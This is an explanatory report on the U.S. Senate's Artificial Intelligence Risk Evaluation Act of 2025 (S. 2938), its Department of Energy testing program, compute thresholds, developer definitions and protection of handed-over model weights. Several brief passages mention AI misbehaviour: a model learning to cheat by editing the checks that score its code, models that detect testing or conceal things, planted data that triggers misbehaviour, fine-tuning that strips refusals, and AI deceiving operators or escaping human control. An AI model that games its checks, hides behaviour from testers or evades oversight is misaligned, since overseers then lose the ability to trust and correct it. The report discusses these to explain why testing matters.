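# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and its Department of Energy testing program

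## What the bill proposes and the problem it answers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a U.S. Senate bill that would require developers of the largest AI systems to join a federal testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill is not law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote almost a year after the bill's introduction.

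### How a model comes by its abilities

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. The case for testing starts from the fact that companies do not program such a model the way they program a spreadsheet.

The weights start out as random values, so the model initially produces gibberish. In the first phase of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training software then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the fragment that actually came next more probable, and it adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialized chips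 that run for weeks or months. The total amount of arithmetic is the model's training compute, which the bill would use to decide which systems are large enough to be covered.

After this phase, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, then set it tasks, score its attempts (with human graders or software) and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests in this second phase. The finished product is still a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model or train it again, for instance to remove the refusals.

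Programmers do not specify everything a model will be able to do. If a model becomes good at finding security holes in software, it does so because the skill helped it predict text or score well in training. The skill is spread across the model's weights in a form that researchers can so far only partly decode. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities it will gain, so they test the model to find out.

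When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers learn that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the instructions were clumsy, it needed a tool it did not have, or its training led it to refuse. Developers and governments use red teams, testers who attack a system as a skilled adversary would, partly to rule out these other explanations. For the same reason, developers often give government testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

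### The sponsors' case

Before release, a developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and outsiders know only what the company publishes or lets them find out. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal objected to this in an announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Blumenthal charged that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without "basic due diligence and testing". Hawley said the technology's risks kept growing "unchecked and underreported", and he wanted Congress and the public to be better informed about them.

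Neither senator named a product or a company. Blumenthal's charge seems exaggerated for the few developers the bill would reach, since the biggest AI companies do test their models before release and publish long accounts of the results. The stronger complaint is that each company picks its own tests, decides when a result is bad enough to matter, and chooses what to publish, all while trying to release its models ahead of its rivals. The senators came closer to that argument in their 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Solender quotes: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

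Hawley's point about information shaped the bill. Section 2 opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. It lists what advancing AI could put at risk, including national security, public safety, civil liberties, and the country's competitiveness and labor market, and concludes that the country needs a secure testing program to "generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". The statement of purposes that follows is narrower than the press coverage might suggest. The program is meant to give Congress the empirical data it needs for federal oversight, so that it can base regulation on test results and protect citizens. Keeping dangerous systems off the market is not a stated purpose. The bar on release looks more like a way to make companies take part and provide data.

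The bill contains no requirement to publish anything, although Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, spoke of giving the public the information it needs to benefit from AI while avoiding its pitfalls. It calls for classified testing, with reports to the participating companies and to Congress.

The senators also disagreed with the White House. On the day of introduction, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quoted a description of the bill that contrasted it with proposals for a "hands-off approach to AI", and noted the administration's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The objection that regulation hampers innovation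 and competition applies less to S. 2938 than to most AI regulation, because the bill sets no safety standard for a model to meet. It still applies in part, because developers would have to spend staff time on the program and could have to hand over their most valuable secrets, including model weights.

### Who tests now, and who would

The federal government already tests AI models without such a law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, evaluates companies' models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the office as the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such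 as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The longer name on that page is recent. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and some have yet to comply, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, "artificial superintelligence" has a more specific meaning. It is AI that could work on its own for long stretches, match or outdo people at most tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that escape human control.

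A second voluntary federal effort began in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on classified testing of AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefense capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the first outside partners receive them. CAISI also has a role in the administration's testing of models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

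The executive branch tests much more than it did when the senators drafted their bill, but it is much less clear that Congress or the public has learned more as a result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Companies can also decline voluntary tests. The stated priorities of both efforts leave out much of what the bill would have the government measure, such as AI systems that deceive their operators or damage to the labor market.

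Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives the job to the Department of Energy rather than CAISI. The department is in large part a science and nuclear weapons agency. Its 17 national laboratories do research in fields from particle physics to cybersecurity. Three of them, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semiautonomous agency within the department that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the sponsors' announcement explains the choice. The most likely reason is that the program would run classified tests on closely guarded technology, and the weapons laboratories have handled such secrets since the 1940s.

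### From licensing to evidence

Two years earlier, on September 8, 2023, the same two senators had announced a tougher framework for AI legislation, summarized in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Their main proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Under the version published by Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit the companies and would keep a public database of serious failures.

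Besides licensing, the framework would have let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy and civil rights, tightened export controls, required watermarks or similar disclosures on deepfakes, and limited generative AI products for children. Blumenthal told a hearing the following week that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

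S. 2938 contains almost none of this. It would not create a license, an independent regulator or a right to sue. Some of the missing provisions went into other bills. Senator Hawley's office lists a proposal with Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to treat AI systems as products and allow liability claims when they cause harm. S. 2938 does go further than the framework on employment. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that mass unemployment was his "nightmare" but that the framework did not deal with it directly. The program in S. 2938 would have to collect data on significant erosion of "healthy labor markets".

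The testing remains, but its purpose is different. Under the framework, testing was a condition of holding a license. Under S. 2938, it would produce evidence, and Congress would write the permanent rules later. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) blurred this difference by describing fines for every day that a tool operates without "government clearance", but the bill does not provide for any clearance. A developer complies by taking part in the program and supplying what the Secretary of Energy requests, and no provision requires its system to pass.

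There is a decent argument for testing models before setting licensing conditions. Whoever writes the conditions has to know which test results should worry them, and in 2023 no federal body had much experience of testing such models. Conditions written then would have been guesses, and they are hard to revise once they are in a statute. The argument against this order is the delay. Blumenthal himself made that argument at the 2023 hearing, where he compared AI to social media and warned of letting the horse out of the barn. While the government learned, any developer that cooperated could go on releasing systems, whatever the tests had found. The program is also somewhat less independent than the framework's oversight body would have been, because the Secretary of Energy is a member of the President's cabinet.

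Licensing still appears in the bill, in the plan that the Secretary would have to give Congress. The plan must recommend "licensing requirements", along with standards, certification procedures and oversight structures, all based on the test data. The drafters seem to have expected the evidence to support roughly the approach they were pursuing in 2023.

### The bill in outline

The bill has five sections. Section 1 gives the short title and Section 2 states the bill's purposes. Section 3 defines fifteen terms that determine much of the bill's reach. For example, an "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Section 4 requires developers of such systems to join the program and, on request, provide materials that may include code, training data and weights. It also bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying,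 and violators pay the daily fine.

Section 5 would require the Secretary of Energy to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Its staff would test systems to estimate how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control, weaponization and threats to critical infrastructure. They would use red teams as capable as sophisticated malicious actors, bring in independent assessors where feasible, report the results to each participant and recommend ways to contain the dangers they found. They would also advise Congress on whether superintelligence is likely to arise and develop options for managing it, up to and including nationalization. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. The program would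 end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

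## Which AI systems and developers are covered

The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 would cover AI systems trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The bill would apply to people based on what they did to the system.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, had already used the figure of 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, sets out the practical reasons lawmakers like such thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the expense means the rules cover only well-funded developers. A developer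 can also estimate the total compute before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities show up only when someone tests the model.

Unlike California's SB 53 and the EU rules on general-purpose models, the bill is not limited to models with a wide range of uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude models that can only play chess or forecast the weather, for example, whatever their training compute. S. 2938 would cover a weather model above its compute threshold. This difference has mattered little so far. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, looked for publicly disclosed audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations, a level below the bill's threshold, and found none.

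### What 10^26 operations amounts to

The usual estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterward takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, so the formula counts only the weights used, called "active" parameters.

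A model with one trillion active parameters would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations at just under 17 trillion training tokens. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25, operations, so the bill would not apply. Training it on 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^26, which is enough for the bill to cover it. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens in the formula.

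Developers can also calculate the total number of operations from the number of chips and days used in training. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit number format, and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that maximum. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 1.45 million chip-days. A developer with 16,000 such chips would reach the threshold in about 90 days, and one with 200,000 in about a week. The bill counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but the chips run at about half the speed in the older 16-bit format, so reaching the threshold would take about twice as long.

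At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the 8-bit run would cost about $70 million, which some companies other than the giants can afford. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired the same 10^26 threshold with a cost test of $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has a separate category for "large" developers with revenues above $500 million. S. 2938 has neither test, so a startup with one very large model and no revenue would have the same duties and face the same minimum fine as Google.

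### How many systems are over the line

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because most developers of the largest models do not disclose their training compute. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in spending, hardware and the number of models released, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is only a rough guide, since Epoch's cautious and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80.

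Estimates for particular models are also uncertain. Epoch's mid-2025 list put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range that extended below the Act's threshold. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold and gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported outside estimates that recent models from OpenAI and xAI had exceeded the threshold and that models from other major laboratories soon would.

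Developers have almost certainly crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by now. A later LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations, or 13 times the threshold, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is an informed outsider's guess, but 200,000 H100s running for three months would perform about that many operations. Google has computing resources on a similar scale, so it would be surprising if it had stayed below the threshold.

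The bill could cover more systems than Epoch counts as models. Epoch counts training runs that start a new model. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so each version that a laboratory builds from the same base could be a separate system.

### Which computation counts

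The formula above covers the first phase of training. Developers now also put a great deal of computation into later phases, which the bill does not address separately. One is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model's better attempts at tasks. It changes the model's weights, so it is very probably "training" under the bill. SB 53, whose definitions CounselStack reproduces, avoids this doubt by expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on frontier AI from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

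It is less clear whether the computation used to generate the attempts counts. Suppose the trillion-parameter model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, goes through reinforcement learning in which it writes 1.5 trillion tokens of attempted answers and learns from them. The learning adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Writing the answers takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 3 × 10^24. If those operations also count, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the developer must join the program.

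Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, raises the same problem. The EU guidelines count the computation used to generate it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, counting everything that contributes directly to updating the released model's weights and listing the exceptions. S. 2938 has no such rule and does not direct the Secretary of Energy to write one.

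The Act's definition of "computing power" adds to the uncertainty about which systems are covered, because it includes the computing resources used to "validate, deploy, and run" a model as well as those used to train it. A model runs each time a customer asks it something, for as long as it is in use. If all of that counted, a system could start below the threshold and cross it through heavy use. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so running it would take 10^26 operations after 500 trillion tokens, which a very large service could process in months.

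The drafters can hardly have wanted that, and the definition of an advanced system suggests otherwise, since it depends on how much computing power a system "was trained using". But the bill uses "computing power" only in that definition and in the definition of the term itself, so "run" would have no effect if only training counted, and courts are reluctant to read statutes that way. The most sensible way to give "run" an effect is to count running a model as part of training, such as to write practice answers or synthetic data. On that reading, the developer in the example above would be covered. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares compute thresholds, found that the EU act and Biden's order did not mention running a model, and S. 2938 would have been better if it had not mentioned it either.

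### Small models made from large ones

A more serious gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters, trained with far more computation than the threshold, generates 20 trillion tokens to train a student with 50 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations, and generating the tokens takes another 4 × 10^25. Even if both count, the total is less than half the threshold. The bill would cover the student only if the computation used to train the teacher also counted, and nothing in its text provides for that.

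The EU guidelines count the compute of the original large model when assessing a distilled one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). New York's RAISE Act also expressly mentioned distilled models when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. But IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that amendments in March 2026 brought the act closely into line with California's law.

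A student is usually weaker than its teacher, so leaving out most small models would be defensible, but the bill would leave out all of them, including any that kept most of a dangerous skill. *Beyond Training* lists four other ways to stay under a training threshold that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a model do more computation when it answers. The last is now routine. A model can make up for some of the effects of less training by trying a problem many times or reasoning at length before it answers.

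The Department of Energy would also have no easy way to check a developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime could independently verify reported training compute by technical means. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating compute from chips and hours and comparing the result with a calculation from parameters and data. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. S. 2938 requires only covered developers to give the Secretary information. A firm that put its total at 9 × 10^25 operations could refuse a request by saying the bill did not apply to it, and the department would have to show otherwise without the firm's records.

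### Who counts as a developer

For systems above the bill's threshold, the bill covers any person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" one for interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" is much narrower, covering only whoever trained the model or started to. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* warns that small drafting choices can expand a law's coverage from a handful of laboratories to nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system. The five verbs in S. 2938 move it some way toward that broader coverage.

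*Designs* and *codes* describe choosing a model's structure and training method and writing the software. Read literally, they cover both the company and the engineers it employs, because "person" in federal law normally includes individuals as well as companies. The bill has no exception for employees, but it seems unlikely that Congress would want each engineer to join the program separately or risk a fine of $1 million a day, and a court would probably apply the requirement to the company instead. An outside contractor that designs part of a system is at greater risk of being covered separately.

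*Produces* most naturally means training the system. If a customer trains a system on rented cloud machines, the customer is a better candidate for its producer than the cloud company, which normally does not control the training run. *Owns* brings in a company that buys a finished system or takes over the laboratory that made it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid coverage by training a model in one company and transferring it to another. The meaning of *owns* is less clear for a model that anyone can download. A firm with a copy of the weights usually has only a license to use the model, so the stronger reading is that it does not own the system.

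*Substantially modifies* is the vaguest of the five, and the bill does not define it. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model right at the bill's compute threshold, the two tests set almost the same limit. The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days.

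The phrase *taking steps to initiate a training run* seems intended to cover developers before a system is finished. This conflicts with the bill's definition of an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, since no such system exists when a run begins. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering a developer that "intends to use" the necessary compute. A court would probably read the same intention into S. 2938, because the phrase would otherwise have very little effect. Even then, the bill does not specify whether reserving the chips counts as a step or whether the run has to be about to start. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the first phase of training, which is at least a point that both sides can identify.

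### A laboratory, a fine-tuner and a host

A laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic would clearly be covered, because it designs, codes, produces and owns its models and sells access to them across the country. The bill makes no exception for systems trained before the law took effect, so the laboratory's existing models above the computing threshold would be covered from the start.

A firm might download a model and fine-tune it to answer questions about insurance claims. If the base model is Llama 3.1, the bill does not cover the firm, because the firm would have to add more than one and a half times the model's original training compute to reach 10^26 operations. If the base model already exceeds that threshold, coverage depends on whether the fine-tuning "substantially" modifies it. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations,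 which is less than a thousandth of a percent of the threshold and far too few to meet the European test.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A similarly small amount of training can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, which is about as substantial as a modification can be for a program that measures danger. If the test is a change in behavior, the person who removes the refusals is a covered developer and the insurance firm probably is not. This seems the better reading given the bill's purposes, but it would leave many firms unable to tell in advance whether they were covered.

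The third firm is an American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers for paying customers. Whether this firm counts as a developer may not matter, because the model may have been trained with too little computing power to be covered. Carnegie noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the 10^26 threshold, even though CAISI's tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) than comparable American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable models only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leading the downloadable ones.

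If a Chinese model is above the threshold, Americans could be using it even though no one within easy reach of US enforcement has to submit it for testing. An American host that runs the model unchanged did not design, code, produce or modify it, so the host is not a covered developer unless holding a copy counts as owning the system. The Chinese laboratory is a covered developer if it made the model for use in commerce with the United States, because the bill does not exclude foreign companies. But if the laboratory had no staff or assets in the United States, it would be hard to make it hand over materials or pay a fine.

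The Act could also discourage hosts from making the Chinese model safer. Extra safety training might count as "substantially modifying" the model and so make the host a covered developer, whereas serving it unchanged would not.

### How the definition could change

S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule. The rule would take effect only after the Secretary sent it to Congress and Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution would have to pass the House and the Senate in the same form and then get the president's signature, or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and provides no expedited Senate procedure, so opponents could filibuster the resolution, and its supporters would then need 60 votes to proceed.

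Congress could change the definition by law even without this clause, but the clause gives the department a formal way to propose a change. The Secretary could suggest more than a different number, for instance a definition based on test results or one that counts a teacher model's compute.

The main argument for keeping the decision with Congress is that the definition determines who must hand over sensitive materials and who faces the daily fine. If the Secretary could change it alone, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in many more companies without a vote in Congress. Epoch had identified more than 30 models above that level by June 2025. Companies planning a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars can also fairly expect to know the rules before they start.

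The 10^26 threshold, however, goes out of date quickly. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued from the 1.3 × 10^27 operations estimated above, the largest run in two years would use more than 300 times the bill's threshold. The threshold would then cover many ordinary commercial models as well as the most advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 standard as intended to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Erben and colleagues would aim a threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's middle projection is about right, 10^26 already covers more than that.

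Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Covering these more efficient models would require lowering the threshold, but that would also bring in more ordinary models. Raising it would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the efficient and dangerous ones. Since changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, there is good reason to let the Secretary propose a different kind of definition and to expect a long debate over it in Congress.

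The EU act gives officials more discretion than S. 2938 does, letting the European Commission update the act's threshold without going back to the full legislature. California's approach is closer to that of S. 2938. Its Department of Technology will advise on the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature will decide whether to change them. The FRONTIER Act falls between these approaches. It would require the Commerce official to review the threshold at least every two years and allow that official to raise it by regulation, but not lower it. A change would apply only to later obligations and take effect at least 180 days after publication.

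Because this power only lets the agency raise the threshold, the agency can only release companies from the rules, which addresses most of the worry about overreach. But an official friendly to the industry could raise the threshold until it covered almost nobody. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by tying the threshold to catastrophic risk and requiring the official to publish the reasons after each review. S. 2938 would be better with something similar. Requiring an act of Congress makes sense when the Secretary wants to cover more companies, but much less sense when the aim is to stop testing models that no longer stand out.

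## What developers must hand over and how it would be protected

Section 4(a) of the bill requires covered developers to participate in the program and to give the Secretary of Energy, "on request", the materials and information "necessary to carry out the program". Under the U.S. Senate text, a request "may include" the system's underlying code, the data used to train it, its weights, its "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about its training and architecture.

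Developers would have to hand over materials only "on request," so the Secretary would decide how much to collect. A developer that received no request would owe nothing beyond participation. The Secretary could test every system through the interface its customers use, without requesting any files, or could demand all five items from every developer in the program's first week. The list is also open-ended, so a request could extend to a company's own safety tests or its records of security incidents.

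The only limit on a request is that the material must be necessary. The bill provides no way to settle a disagreement about what is necessary, sets no deadline for an answer, and creates no appeal within the department. A developer that thought a request was excessive could refuse and risk the daily fine, or ask a court to block the request, but most would probably comply.

The bill does not define "participate" either. Section 4 makes participation compulsory, although Section 5 directs the program to "offer" testing, which sounds voluntary. Participation presumably includes submitting a system for testing and having engineers answer the testers' questions.

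### What testers could learn from each item

With ordinary outside access, a tester types questions into a system and reads its answers, as a customer would. The developer can see the questions, and the tester sees only the answers that get past the developer's filters.

Having the weights would make the biggest difference to testing. Testers could run the model on the government's own computers, where the developer could not watch. That matters for classified tests, because a well-informed question about nuclear weapons can itself be secret. Testers could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as a hostile government would with a stolen copy. And they could examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which researchers use to look for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested or is concealing something.

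The weights are also the worst thing to have stolen, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) describes weights as billions of dollars of research and investment in a file that fits on a thumb drive. This is only a slight exaggeration, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about as much as the largest thumb drives hold.

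Chinese companies already copy some of these abilities without the weights. In a September 2026 advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six of them of extracting billions of tokens from American models through outside access, which saved them time and money. Stolen weights would be worth much more to these companies because they would get the whole model at once, possibly before its developer had released it.

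"Interface engine" is an unusual term, and the drafters may have meant "inference engine", the software that loads the weights and calculates the answers. The words "or other implementation" probably cover that software anyway, along with the filters, hidden instructions and tools that surround a model in a finished product. With these, testers could find out whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that someone who stole the model would leave out. If the implementation leaked, rivals would learn how the developer runs its model cheaply, and attackers could study the filters for ways around them.

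The underlying code includes the programs that trained the model. Testers could search it for mistakes that they would find only by luck with outside access. For example, if the scoring software rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of checks, and the model can edit those checks, it may learn to cheat. A tester who had read the code would know to look for that. A thief with only the code would still have to pay for the training run, but would save years of engineering.

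Training data is by far the largest item. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text take up 80 terabytes. Testers could search it for dangerous material, such as laboratory methods for making a virus more contagious, or for text that someone planted to make the model misbehave in response to a trigger. They could also check whether it contained their own test questions, since a model can score well on questions it has memorized. A leak could harm customers and publishers as well as the developer, because the data may include customers' conversations and licensed works. It could also give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits.

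Details of training and architecture would help the department check a developer's compute figure, which would otherwise be difficult. They would also help testers interpret a high score, which would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere if the developer had trained it on exercises much like the tests. This information may be the hardest of the five to protect, because the most valuable parts could fit in a few pages or in someone's memory. A rival with enough chips could use them to train a comparable model without stealing any weights.

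### The laws that would apply

S. 2938 has no rules on where the department would store these materials, who could see them, how many copies it could make, or when it would have to return or delete them. It does not mention trade secrets or public-records requests. Existing laws fill some of these gaps.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to give their information an acceptable level of security and requires inspectors general to check the results every year, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025). This general duty includes nothing specific to model weights.

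The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. But the act punishes disclosure, and an official who fails to patch a server has not disclosed anything in the ordinary sense.

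The act also covers the national laboratories poorly. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States. Private contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so most of the scientists who might handle the weights are not federal employees. A separate federal law against stealing trade secrets applies to anyone, but only if they intended to benefit someone other than the owner.

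Contracts and security clearances would also restrain laboratory staff, though the contracts may need updating. An audit summarized in the inspector general's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) found problems including outdated contracts, policies or requirements on the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts "trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential", as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Trade Secrets Rule Summary*. Model weights would almost certainly qualify, and properly classified records have a separate exemption. A document about a training method that the company had already partly described in public would be a harder case.

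In such a case, the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Handling information of a private business, foreign government, or an international organization* would require the company to explain why the information was confidential. The department would consider the company's views but make the final decision itself, according to the rule's version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The department's public-records rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) have a separate section protecting sensitive information about the power grid. The sponsors could have written something similar for AI developers.

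Because S. 2938 does not expressly guarantee confidentiality, a developer whose trade secrets the department disclosed would also have a weaker case for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets submitted to a federal agency can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. But Monsanto had a claim only for data it had submitted while the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality.

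None of these laws would require the department to delete the weights after testing, or clearly stop it from using them in other research. The bill limits requests to what the program needs, but it does not limit what the department does with the material afterward. A sensible Secretary would settle these points in an agreement with each developer, but the bill does not require one.

### The department's security record

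In April 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that sharing model weights with the government "merely opens up additional vectors for attack". It was objecting to Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill, which contains the same testing program. The foundation cited 159 successful intrusions at the Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014, the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and a July 2025 breach of the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

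*USA Today* counted the 159 intrusions in incident reports it obtained under FOIA. Its article, reposted by the Iowa State University College of Engineering, reports 1,131 attempted attacks over 48 months. In 53 cases the attackers gained full administrative control of a system, according to The Washington Times (2015). Nextgov's *Hackers Entered Energy Department Computers More than 150 Times* (2015) reported that 90 of the intrusions affected the Office of Science and only 19 affected the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department blacked out the details of the attacks, so readers can infer little from the total about what the intruders took.

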